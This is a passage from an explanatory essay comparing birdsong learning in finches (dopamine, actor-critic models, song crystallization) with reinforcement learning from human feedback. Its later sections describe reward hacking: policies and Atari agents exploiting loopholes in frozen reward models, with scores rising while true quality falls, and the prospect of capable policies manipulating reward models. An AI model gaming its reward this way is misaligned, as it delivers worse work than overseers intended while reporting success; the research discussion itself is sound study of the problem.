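*Dual neuromodulatory dynamics underlie birdsong learning* (Qi, Schreiner and colleagues, 2025) found that inputs from the song-producing circuits, as well as midbrain dopamine cells, raise dopamine in Area X while a bird sings. These inputs act through acetylcholine, another chemical that neurons use to influence their neighbours. Young birds need both chemicals to learn their songs, but only dopamine changes with the quality of each rendition.

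Qi's earlier dissertation describes experiments that separate the two routes. Electrically stimulating HVC released both dopamine and acetylcholine in the song part of the basal ganglia. Blocking one type of acetylcholine receptor reduced the dopamine released by stimulating HVC, but not the dopamine released by stimulating the midbrain. Blocking the receptor also slowed learning without reducing how much the birds sang. The evidence that acetylcholine doesn't depend on song quality is slightly less clear than the paper's summary suggests. On one measure of how mature a syllable sounded, acetylcholine was higher for the best tenth of renditions than for the worst, but it didn't follow changes from one rendition to the next.

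One reading is that acetylcholine contributes to the general rise in dopamine that Kasdin and colleagues had to subtract, and the score appears as small fluctuations around that level. If so, a component can be essential to learning from a score without carrying any information about the score.

### One score for several syllables

A young finch has to match each syllable of his song to some part of the tutor's song. An earlier actor-critic model assumed that he compares each syllable with the tutor's syllable in the same position. Toutounji and colleagues tested this with young males that learned a two-syllable song from recordings. Once a bird had learned the song, they switched the recording to one with two new syllables, pitched two semitones above and two semitones below a syllable he already sang. Seven of eight birds moved the old syllable to one of the new pitches and adapted a call,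 a sound from outside the song, to match the other, whether or not the positions matched. The position-based model correctly predicted which sound would go to which target in only three of the eight birds.

Toutounji and colleagues found that a single actor with a single critic can't explain how efficiently the birds learn several syllables. Their alternative gives each syllable or call its own actor and critic but has all of them learn from one shared score. For each target, the bird takes the closest match among his sounds, and the score is the average of these best matches:

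R = (1/M) × Σᵢ maxⱼ Rᵢⱼ,

where M is the number of targets and Rᵢⱼ is how well sound j matches target i.

Suppose a bird has two syllables, A and B, and two targets. A matches the targets at 0.6 and 0.5, and B at 0.2 and 0.3. A is the best match for both, so the score is 0.55 and small changes in B make no difference to it. If A then moves towards the first target and its matches become 0.9 and 0.1, B becomes the best match for the second target. The score is now 0.6, and it will rise if B gets closer to that target. The two syllables have divided the work between them although the bird has only one score. A simpler rule, in which each sound moves to its nearest target, often sent both sounds to the same target in simulations of two birds that had in fact matched both. (The full model also gives syllables priority over calls, which this example leaves out.)

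This model assigned sounds to targets correctly in all eight birds, and the team had fitted the shape of its reward to other experiments. The fitted reward fell almost to zero far from a target, so the model made the surprising prediction that a syllable four semitones away would get no guidance and stay where it was. None of six new birds moved such a syllable to the target. In five, a call or another sound took its place, and the old syllable dropped partly or completely out of the song. A distant sound therefore gets almost no reward for moving in any direction, unlike the long answers in the first section, which earned ever higher scores from a straight-line reward model.

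The birds' behaviour alone doesn't show that they use a critic. When Toutounji and colleagues removed the critic from their single-syllable model and let the actor learn directly from the score, the model fitted the data equally well. That is less surprising if the expected score mainly affects how noisy learning is. They preferred the version with a critic because it fits recordings of dopamine cells better. Their experiments dealt only with pitch, so they don't show whether birds combine other features of their sounds into one score in the same way.

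### From trial and error to a stable song

An artificial actor-critic system would lose its skill if its actor were deleted. But Chen and Goldberg point out that an adult finch keeps his song after damage to Area X or to the pathway from it to LMAN. By adulthood, the song must be stored somewhere else.

One explanation is that the bird has two pathways from HVC to the motor region RA. The first runs through Area X and LMAN and learns by trial and error. The second is direct and learns more slowly, by taking over changes that the first keeps making. In a babbling juvenile, LMAN drives most of the activity in RA, and HVC gradually takes control as the song matures. The clearest evidence of this transfer comes from pitch training in adults. Switching off LMAN undoes a pitch change learned that day, but not one the bird has kept up for several days.

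In *A synaptic locus of song learning*, Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues (2026) switched off particular sets of connections in young finches and identified the ones in the basal ganglia where rapid changes in song begin. With these connections off, the birds' songs went back towards a less mature version, according to Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*. Circuits later in the pathway took over the changes within hours, whereas pitch changes in adults seem to need several days.

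Schreiner and colleagues also briefly increased activity in the basal ganglia. They measured learning by how much a rendition resembled the bird's own later singing, much as Kasdin and colleagues did. By that measure the birds learned faster, but their songs could end up as worse copies of the tutor's. So, at least when experimenters interfere, a bird's progress towards his own adult song isn't always progress towards the tutor's song.

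*Weight Transfer in the Reinforcement Learning Model of Songbird Acquisition* (Tran and Koulakov, 2024) uses a computer model to show how the transfer could work. In the model, connections from HVC to Area X change in proportion to δ, the current reward minus its average. The direct connections from HVC to RA receive no reward signal. They follow a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, so they gradually copy what the pathway through Area X makes RA do. In the main simulation, the learning-rate parameter for copying was a tenth of the one for trial and error.

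Tran and Koulakov trained the model for 20,000 rounds. When they turned off trial-and-error learning early, the model learned badly. When they left it on for 5,000 rounds and then cut the link from Area X, the song was unaffected because the direct pathway already contained it. The model learned slightly less well than older ones in which trial and error changes the direct pathway itself. Tran and Koulakov chose the timing of the copying rule mathematically to reproduce the first pathway's connections exactly. Their result shows that such a transfer is possible, but a real bird probably copies less exactly.

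An advantage of slow copying is that a change has to last before it becomes part of the stable song. As a made-up example, suppose trial and error raises a syllable's pitch by 20 Hz, and each hour the direct pathway takes on a fifth of the change it doesn't yet supply. After one hour it supplies 4 Hz, and after ten hours about 18 Hz. If the change was a mistake that the bird corrects after an hour, the direct pathway has absorbed only 4 Hz, and it then loses a fifth of what remains each hour.

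The arrangement may also protect what the bird already knows. Finches add syllables one after another. A learner that keeps adjusting the same connections can overwrite an old skill while acquiring a new one, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Chen and Goldberg suggest that once the direct pathway controls the early syllables, Area X can experiment with the next one without damaging the earlier ones.

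On this account, crystallization fixes the policy, but the bird can keep scoring his own singing. The dopamine cells that responded to distorted syllables were in adult birds, whose songs had already crystallized.

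## What can still change in an adult bird's song?

An adult zebra finch sings nearly the same song every time. His song circuits might no longer be able to change, like a language model frozen at release, or they might still be able to change while constant correction keeps the song stable. Experimenters can distinguish these possibilities by disturbing the song and then removing the disturbance. If the song changes and later returns, the bird's performance changed while the target he compares it with stayed the same. If it doesn't return, he may have adopted a new target, or he may be unable to get back to the old one. In most such experiments the song returns, so an adult finch seems to keep learning, but towards a target that no longer changes.

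### Decay after deafening

Adult song depends on hearing in some species, although biologists once thought it did not. Konishi reported in 1965 that deafening had little effect on the songs of adult white-crowned sparrows, unlike those of young ones. But Nordeen and Nordeen showed in 1992 that adult male zebra finches need to hear themselves to keep their songs stable. *Decrystallization of adult birdsong by perturbation of auditory feedback* (Leonardo and Konishi, 1999) reports that six to eight weeks after deafening, a male zebra finch adds some syllables, drops others, repeats syllables as if stuttering, and changes their order. Bengalese finches, which also learn their song once, lose stability sooner. *Neural circuit-wide analysis of changes to gene expression during deafening-induced birdsong destabilization* (2023) describes rapid changes in birds studied 4 to 14 days after surgery.

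This decay may happen because the song circuits drift when nothing corrects them. Alternatively, the brain may still be comparing the song with its target and treating the missing sound as an error, which actively changes the song. Brainard and Doupe (2000), in *Auditory feedback in learning and maintenance of vocal behaviour*, favour the second explanation because destroying LMAN prevents the decay. Adults don't need LMAN for singing, so removing it shouldn't stop the circuits from drifting.

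But LMAN also adds random variation to song, and Yazaki-Sugiyama notes that adults sing less variably without it. The lesion might therefore prevent decay by removing variation that would otherwise build up, whether or not LMAN carries an error signal. An experiment on AIV, an auditory region that sends signals towards the dopamine cells, is harder to explain this way. *A role for descending auditory cortical projections in songbird vocal learning* reports that after researchers deafened 15 birds and lesioned their AIV, the birds' songs decayed more slowly over the next two weeks than those of deafened birds with an intact AIV. The birds were only 75 to 80 days old, though, and their songs had not yet crystallized. The active explanation looks more likely, but this experiment doesn't establish it for adults.

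Deafening also can't show whether the target survives, because the experimenters can't give the bird his hearing back.

### Recovery from a distorted song

Leonardo and Konishi got around this by distorting what adults heard. They used five male zebra finches aged 130 to 300 days. For three, a computer repeatedly recorded a tenth of a second of song and played it back, so the bird heard an echo on top of his own singing. For the other two, the computer recognised one chosen syllable and played a stored copy of it each time the bird sang it.

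After one to four months, four of the five birds sang very differently. All three birds with the echo stuttered, added new syllables and lost some control of their vocal organ. In one of them, the probability of singing his usual sequence of syllables fell to a sixth of its earlier value within a month. Conditional entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next syllable from the current one, rose significantly in all three birds. It is 0 bits if each syllable always has the same successor, and 1 bit if each has two equally likely successors. Two of the three birds could still hear quiet sounds in a hearing test, so the playback had not simply deafened them.

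When the echo stopped, all three birds returned to their original songs over about two to four months. The team followed one of them for a year after he recovered and saw no further change. The two birds with the stored syllable gave less clear results. One never changed during 11 weeks of playback. The other developed a distorted version of the chosen syllable and had only partly recovered eight months after the playback ended.

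The three full recoveries show that something preserved the old song through months of abnormal singing. It may have been a memory of how the song should sound, but it could also have been just a motor habit. Even when their songs were at their worst, the birds occasionally sang the original version, so their motor circuits could still produce it.

### Teaching an adult a new pitch

Pitch experiments give a better test. Adult Bengalese finches still vary their song slightly from one rendition to the next. Tumer and Brainard (2007), in *Performance variability enables adaptive plasticity of 'crystallized' adult birdsong*, used a computer to measure the pitch of a chosen syllable as the bird sang and to disrupt some renditions with a burst of noise, depending on their pitch. The birds rapidly shifted the syllable's pitch to avoid the noise, without changing the rest of the song.

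UCSF (2007) reports that researchers moved syllables completely outside their original pitch range by gradually making the noise harder to escape. Tumer says such large changes have to be made in steps. A made-up example suggests why. Suppose a bird's renditions average 600 Hz with a standard deviation of 5 Hz, and noise covers every rendition below a threshold. If the threshold is 600 Hz, half the renditions escape, so the bird can learn which ones turn out better. Only about 3 in 100,000 escape if it is 620 Hz. Almost everything he sings then sounds equally bad, his expected score falls to match, and he has almost nothing to learn from. If the threshold instead rises by 5 Hz whenever his average catches up with it, about 16% of renditions escape at the start of each step.

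When the noise stops, the pitch goes back to where it was. Yazaki-Sugiyama takes this as evidence that birds keep a song template after crystallization. *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird* (2024) tested whether the return depends on hearing by using noise to shift the pitch of a syllable in ten birds and then deafening them. The birds did not return to their original pitch. Because the surgery was stressful and the birds stayed silent for an average of 2.3 days afterwards, the team also tested birds that were already deaf when they learned a pitch shift from light signals. Those birds didn't recover either, although they had no surgery between learning the shift and the test. Returning to an old motor habit shouldn't require hearing, so adults seem to recover, at least for pitch, by comparing what they hear with a stored target.

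Headphone experiments make the difference between target and performance even clearer. *A simple computational principle predicts vocal adaptation dynamics across age* describes birds that wore miniature headphones that played their own songs back with the pitch shifted by one semitone (100 cents). If a bird's target is 600 Hz and the headphones raise the pitch by a semitone, he hears himself at about 636 Hz and has to sing at about 566 Hz to hear 600 Hz again. The birds changed their pitch in the opposite direction to the shift. If they had adopted the shifted sound as their new target, they would have had no error to correct. Young adults corrected faster and further than older ones, which suggests that performance becomes harder to change with age even when the target stays the same.

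### Changing the score directly

Noise and headphones change what the bird hears, but other experiments show that adults also learn from signals unrelated to the sound of their song. In *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain*, researchers stimulated the birds' skin instead of playing noise, and the birds still shifted their pitch. This learning required dopamine inputs to Area X, which the researchers destroyed in five birds. The lesions did not significantly change how much the birds' pitch varied, so they still had variation to learn from.

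For *Expression of FoxP2 in the basal ganglia regulates vocal motor sequences*, researchers used viruses to make the dopamine terminals in Area X respond to light, so that light excited them in some adults and inhibited them in others. Over 3 to 12 days, they delivered light pulses during one syllable, depending on its pitch. Both sets of birds changed the syllable's pitch in later renditions, as in the same research group's earlier experiments. The juvenile recordings in the previous section could only link dopamine to later changes in song, whereas here dopamine caused the changes.

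The researchers had given the birds a false score without changing the target or what the birds heard. By the third day, exciting the terminals had also made all the birds in that group repeat syllables more often at the beginning or end of their songs, although the light depended only on the pitch of one syllable.

Given these results, a finch with a crystallized song is more like a policy still training on a frozen reward model than like a released language model. His song is stable because it already scores well. Tumer and Brainard suggest that the remaining variation helps him keep it stable by letting him correct for changes in his vocal system caused by ageing or injury.

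### Does company help adults learn?

Young birds learn better from live tutors than from recordings, but it was unclear whether company would affect how adults learn to avoid noise. Company might even hinder this learning, because the circuit that drives song learning is less active when a male sings to a female. In *Social context affects sequence modification learning in birdsong* (2025), Fortkord and Veit tested six adult male Bengalese finches alone, with a female and with another male. Bengalese finches can often follow one syllable with any of several others. A computer played noise over one of these continuations for four or five days, but left a tenth of recordings free of noise to measure what the bird had learned.

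| Company | Average fall in the targeted continuation |
|---|---|
| None | 38.8% |
| A female | 46.0% |
| Another male | 63.6% |

Five of the six birds learned more with another male than alone, but the overall effect of company was not statistically significant. The birds did learn significantly faster in company, but Fortkord and Veit calculated speed by dividing the amount learned by the number of songs, and the birds sang less in company. Their measure would therefore be higher in company even if a bird learned the same amount each day. The experiment shows that company doesn't prevent adult learning, and company may help. Any such help wouldn't come from giving the bird a song to copy, because only the noise determined which continuation it should avoid.

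### Adding syllables after the sensitive period

The adults described so far altered or rearranged syllables they already had. Heim and colleagues got adult zebra finches to add new ones by lifting inhibition in HVC. They first used a drug that blocks GABA's action. Five birds received the drug for an hour while hearing recordings of their own songs with two syllables swapped, and all five sang one or two new syllables. But two of four birds that received the drug without any recording also sang new syllables. Heim and colleagues think the drug mostly uncovered sounds that inhibition normally suppresses.

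In their main experiment, they used light to silence inhibitory cells only while the bird was listening. Six birds heard an unfamiliar two-syllable song 200 times a day for four weeks. Four weeks after that, all six were singing two to seven new syllables each. Four control birds, which got the same light and recordings but had no light-sensitive channel in their cells, added none. The treated birds' average rose from 5.7 different syllables to 9.7. They mostly added the new syllables at the end of the old song and kept its original syllables in the same order.

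The new syllables were less similar to the recording (36%) than to the birds' existing syllables (53%), so there is no sign that the birds had memorised a new target. Heim and colleagues suggest several reasons for the mismatch, including that the artificial song was too different from the original tutor's to get through the birds' auditory filters. We also can't tell whether hearing the song mattered, because every bird whose inhibitory cells were silenced also heard it. The treatment may have loosened control of the birds' performance without restoring their ability to memorise a song.

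Permanently silencing the same kind of cell has a different effect. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that zebra finches' songs degraded after researchers genetically muted inhibitory cells in HVC, and then recovered. The recovery did not require the circuit through LMAN that juveniles need to learn their songs. So an adult may have more than one way to restore his song, and some may not involve the trial-and-error learning that returns a shifted pitch to normal.

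*Neuroestrogen synthesis modifies neural representations of learned song without altering vocal imitation* (Vahaba, Hecsh and Remage-Healey, 2020) also reports late song changes, an incidental finding in a study of whether oestrogen made in the brain helps young finches memorise a tutor's song. Several birds still had highly variable songs at day 130, when song should be stable. After these birds met other adult males, their songs became more stereotyped, and six of eight birds added, dropped or modified syllables.

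This bird may have updated his target as an adult, since he had met new males he could copy. But new syllables alone don't show that he copied anyone, and his unstable song might have settled in time without company. The birds had also had probes in their brains as juveniles for the oestrogen study. Vahaba and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure might have delayed the end of the sensitive period, for instance by causing inflammation. The observation is better evidence about birds whose learning was unfinished than about adults with crystallized songs.

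### Species that keep revising their songs

Zebra finches and Bengalese finches learn their songs once (closed-ended learners), while canaries and European starlings can modify theirs as adults (open-ended learners). The period for memorising songs lasts a month or less in zebra finches but a lifetime in starlings, according to *Difficulties when Assessing Birdsong Learning Programmes under Field Conditions*.

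*Seasonal regulation of singing-driven gene expression associated with song plasticity* describes how canaries revise their songs each year. A young male starts singing in his first summer, practises through the autumn, and by late winter has a crystallized song, which he sings through the spring and early summer. By his second autumn the song has loosened into something like practice song again, and by late winter it has recrystallized with some changes.

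A starling's target must change if he goes on memorising songs as an adult. But a change in an adult's repertoire doesn't prove that his target has changed. Canaries revise their songs every year. A syllable that a canary first sings as an adult could come from a song he has just heard, but he might also have memorised it when young or made it up.

Perineuronal nets, meshes of large molecules that surround some neurons, often inhibitory ones, may explain part of the difference between closed- and open-ended species. In zebra finches the nets develop in the song regions around the end of the sensitive period, and birds without a tutor, whose sensitive period lasts longer, have fewer of them in HVC (Cornez, ter Haar and colleagues, 2015, *Anatomically Discrete Sex Differences in Neuroplasticity in Zebra Finches*). In adult canaries the nets decrease each autumn, when the birds start to revise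 their songs (Cornez, Valle and colleagues, 2021, *Perineuronal nets in HVC and plasticity in male canary song*). Both patterns fit the idea that the nets keep a learned song stable, but they are only correlations, and testosterone levels also change with the seasons. Heim and colleagues' finches added syllables without any hormonal treatment, so seasonal hormone changes can't be the only way an adult's song becomes open to change.

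*Correlated evolution between repertoire size and song plasticity* (2019) compared many species, correcting for how closely related they are. Species that change their songs as adults had significantly larger repertoires of both syllables and songs. Repertoires help males attract females and defend territories, so sexual selection for large repertoires could explain why some species evolved to keep learning. If a male can still revise his song, females may also be able to use it to judge his present condition, not only his condition as a nestling.

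The pattern has exceptions. Marsh warblers appear to learn a large repertoire in a single year, while North Island saddlebacks modify their songs for several years and still have small repertoires. In many species that change their songs as adults, the repertoire doesn't grow with age, so a larger repertoire can't be the only benefit of changing. Other birds recognise a zebra finch by his song, so he might be harder to recognise if it kept changing.

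### The tutor's song or his own?

When an adult zebra finch recovers from a disturbance, he returns to his own earlier song, which is never an exact copy of his tutor's. Yazaki-Sugiyama suggests that the tutor's song guides learning in juveniles, and that a template of the bird's own song takes over in adults. The recovering adult may be using this template.

Besides the loss of the connection from NCM to HVC by adulthood, other evidence from the brain fits this. Neurons throughout the song system respond most strongly to the bird's own song. LMAN neurons respond to the tutor's song in juveniles, but they don't respond to a first tutor's song if the bird has relearned from a second tutor and his song no longer resembles the first's. But neurons can respond to a song without the bird using it as a target. Canopoli, Herbst and Hahnloser (2014), cited in Yazaki-Sugiyama's review, also found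 that NCM is involved in reversing learned changes in adult song. If NCM holds the tutor memory, adults may still be using it.

The recoveries don't show whether an adult bird compares his song with his tutor's or with his own earlier song. A bird guided by his tutor's song might also return to his earlier version, because whatever limited his first copy could limit the second. A better test would use a syllable whose pitch clearly differs from the tutor's. Suppose the tutor sings it at 620 Hz and the adult at 600 Hz, and experimenters use noise to push the adult up to 640 Hz. When the noise stops, a bird guided by the tutor's song should stop at about 620 Hz, because going lower would make the match worse. A bird guided by his own earlier song should continue down to 600 Hz.

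Adult song also changes slowly when nothing disturbs it. Hamaide, Lukacova and colleagues (2020), in *In vivo assessment of the neural substrate linked with vocal imitation accuracy*, recorded 14 males between day 65 and day 200. The gaps between syllables kept getting shorter even after the songs had crystallized, so the birds sang gradually faster. Over the whole period, their songs also became more similar to their tutors'. If a template of his own song had taken over at crystallization, a bird should have stopped getting closer to his tutor then. But the period includes several weeks before crystallization, when birds are expected to improve anyway, so the overall rise in similarity is weak evidence about adults.

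A finch's template of his tutor's song works like a reward model in RLHF, but a template of his own song would work more like the frozen copy of the policy used in the KL penalty. That penalty discourages good changes as well as bad ones. Developers make the copy before they train the policy on the reward model, but a finch would form a template of his own song after months of practice, so he would preserve whatever he had learned by then, including his mistakes.

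## What goes wrong when a reward model is frozen?

A young finch practises for weeks against a memory of his tutor's song that hardly changes, and his own song keeps getting closer to it. But a language model trained on a frozen reward model usually improves at first and then gets worse, while its reward score continues to rise. How soon quality starts to fall depends on how much data the reward model was trained on, how far the policy moves from its starting point, and which outputs the reward model misjudges.

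### Why score and quality come apart

In the first section's answer-length example, the frozen reward model failed on answers longer than any that raters had compared. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same pattern in large models. When strong optimisation pushes a policy beyond the range of the comparisons, superficial features that used to correlate with quality can dominate the score.

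A reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers don't cancel out during training, because training favors answers that are scored too high. If a bad answer gets too high a score, the policy learns to produce it more often. Scoring a good answer too low does less harm, since other good answers can usually take its place. The policy therefore shifts toward overrated answers even when the reward model scores answers too high no more often than too low.

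Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separate two versions of this problem. The milder one is noise. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and that both follow bell curves with mean zero. The expected quality of an answer is then

score × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and the rest of its score is luck. An answer that scores 6 is still better on average than one that scores 4, so if noise like this were the only problem, more optimisation would never make the policy worse. The problem is more serious when the relationship between score and quality changes outside the training data. Gao and colleagues think this is the main reason true quality falls.

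*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an error is also harmless if, like a constant added to every score, it doesn't affect which answers training favours. Average accuracy on old comparisons is therefore a poor guide to whether a frozen model is safe to train on. Developers need to know how accurate it is on the answers that training will make common.

### The overoptimisation curve

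Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before quality falls. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, in place of true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and froze them. They then optimised against the frozen models using reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

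One of the study's prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" as the best of 10 answers. It scored 0.23 on that model and 0.48 on the gold reward. The best of 100 was a muddled sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the small model but −0.34 on the gold reward. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was back up to 0.55. Results for a single prompt are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves.

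To describe these curves, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised policy was from the starting one by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward was

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of only about 5.9. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

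As an illustration, take the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1 and β = 0.5 (made-up values).

| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 36 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 64 | 8 | −0.32 |

The policy makes about three quarters of its possible gain by a KL divergence of 1. Its quality stays within 10% of the peak between 4 and 16, so a developer who overshoots slightly loses little quality but has little warning of the decline that follows. By 64, the policy is worse than when it started. The frozen reward model's score doesn't reveal this decline, because in the experiments it kept rising roughly in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence.

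The peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), so it is very sensitive to β. If β is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20, and the gain at the peak rises from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had smaller values of β, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. A policy can therefore train for much longer against a better frozen reward model. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

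Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. Direct alignment methods train the policy directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence that performance rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

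The 2022 experiments couldn't include mistakes that human raters make about what they want, because the gold reward was itself a model. They also left out deliberate manipulation of the reward model, because the policies were too weak to do it. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for policies that can, and this warning matters more now that models are far more capable.

### More comparisons help slowly

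If a frozen model fails because its training data are too limited, developers could collect more data before freezing it. In Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. More comparisons beyond that raised the gold reward, but the researchers found no simple rule for how much.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true qualities of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If raters make M comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most K, its gain can't exceed

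σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and they reveal nothing about any others. At best, then, the policy picks the finest of the relevant answers among those 2M, and the best of many random draws from a bell curve improves only very slowly as the number of draws grows.

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. A small K keeps the policy from using all the information in the comparisons, while a K well above log(pM) lets the policy move further than the data support and risks overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting K grow with log(pM).

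Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. If p = 1 and we ignore constants, 500 times as much data lets the policy move about twice as far. The possible gain depends on the square root of that distance, which rises by only about 40%.

To test this, the team fitted reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to the judgements of a gold reward model with 70 billion, varying the number of judgements, M, from 600 to 300,000. They then selected among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward at any level of selection. A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, and about 95% or 96% when the judgements contained realistic noise. For the smallest reward model, a line in log M fitted about as well, so the exact shape remains uncertain. The data do rule out growth as fast as √M.

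These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and never trained a policy. The theory also assumes that raters choose the pairs before anything is known about the answers' quality. The bound therefore applies to data collected in advance and doesn't limit what raters could contribute by judging the answers a policy learns to write.

### Training a new agent on a frozen model

Training a new agent with a frozen reward model is a demanding test of how much the model has learned. Ibarz and colleagues ran this test on the nine Atari games described in the first section. For each game, they took the reward model from their most successful run, in which it had learned from 6,800 labels while an agent trained alongside it. They froze it and used it to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps.

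The new agent, trained on the frozen reward model, did not do significantly better than agents trained with online updating in any of the nine games, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, its true score fell sharply once it discovered loopholes in the reward model, while the reward model's score shot up. With online updating, performance also sometimes dropped for a while as the reward model's score rose, especially with noisy labels, but reward hacking persisted only when the reward model was frozen.

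The frozen models had some advantages in this comparison, since each came from the best available run and was fully trained before the new agent started. A program supplied the labels, so human error can't explain the loopholes. However, the collapse occurred in only three of the nine games, the three that Ibarz and colleagues had added because they are hard to explore. Perhaps a reward model for such a game learns mainly about the few routes its first agent took, and a new agent takes other routes, but the experiment didn't test this.

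McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied one cause of these failures more closely in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run. While an agent trained on a reward model, a program compared clips of the agent's behaviour to label them for the reward model. The team varied how long the agent practised between rounds of labelling. Total practice ranged up to 8 million steps, but the number of comparisons stayed the same. They then froze each reward model and trained new agents on it, 50 for each amount of practice.

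More practice improved the original agents but made the new agents worse. This is probably because an agent that practises longer between rounds soon runs well, so most of the labelled clips show good running. With 1 million steps of practice, the clips covered a wider range of quality. A reward model trained mostly on good running can help a good runner improve, but it may give a beginner poor guidance about how to start running. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and they didn't find the same effect in a simpler environment. But their result shows that a developer can't judge a reward model by the agent trained alongside it, because the reward models that produced the worst new agents would have looked best by that measure.

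Both experiments are harder tests than freezing the reward model for an agent already in training. A new agent starts with clumsy behaviour and may find loopholes that the first agent never came near. An agent already in training starts from behaviour that annotators have just judged, and it departs from that behaviour only as fast as training changes it. These failures matter if developers want to reuse a reward model with a different algorithm or a more capable policy, but they don't show that the original agents would have failed if labelling had stopped near the end of training.

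*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), whose method Ibarz and colleagues built on, comes closest to testing what happens when a reward model stops updating. In one variation, all the labels were collected at the start of training, and the agent then continued without new ones. It often did poorly. In Pong, a simple tennis game, the reward model sometimes captured only part of the game, so the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

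But this variation stopped the labelling about as early as possible, when the agent could hardly play. Developers usually have to decide whether to stop once a policy is already competent. To inform that decision, an experiment would have to stop the updates at several points in the same training run and let the agent continue from each.

### What freezing is good for

A frozen model always gives the same answer the same score, so developers can use it to compare checkpoints, algorithms and settings. Scores from successive versions of an updated model can't be compared directly, because the human preferences used in training determine only the differences between scores. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their reward model every 100,000 steps so that its scores had the same average and spread over all the labelled clips. As new clips were added, a score of 0.1 could come to represent a different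 level of play. A frozen model's score can also rise without quality improving, but developers can plot it against occasional human judgements to see where the two diverge.

Ibarz and colleagues found that training with a finished reward model didn't produce a significantly better agent in any game. They had expected it to help, because a fixed target should make learning easier. At least in their experiments, a changing reward model seems to have done the agents little harm.

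The benefit for auditing is more convincing. If developers test a reward model for bias towards long answers and then freeze it, the result still applies at the end of training. If they refit the reward model, they have to repeat the test.

Developers may even be able to forecast how much a fixed model will help. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, start with a modest set of answers that several people have rated. From these ratings and the fixed model's scores they estimate two numbers, A and B, and predict that the average human rating will rise by

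A√K + BK

when optimisation moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of K. This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve, with A in place of α and −B in place of β. A equals √2 times the correlation between scores and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. B captures how the relationship changes as high-scoring answers become more common, which the overall correlation can miss.

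Suppose the correlation is 0.5, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and B is −0.3. At K = 0.1 the first term is 0.22 and the second is −0.03, so the forecast gain is 0.19. On held-out ratings of summaries, translations and stories, forecasts using both terms were more accurate than those using A alone. However, when Choi and colleagues trained a language model, the gain was about half that of the idealised reweighting. They checked their forecasts only up to K = 0.1, so the method can help a team plan small amounts of optimisation but can't locate the peak of the curve.

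Freezing saves labour too. People provided most of the Atari labels after training had begun, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons yield only a few hundred bits of information per hour of human time. Retraining a reward model also takes computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek gives this as one reason for avoiding learned reward models on reasoning problems in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

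### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual safeguard is the KL penalty, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it affected quality in much the same way as stopping training sooner. The gold reward at any given KL divergence was about the same with or without the penalty, which only made the policy settle at a smaller divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings, but it suggests that a penalty mainly helps developers avoid training past the point where the gold reward peaks, without raising that peak.

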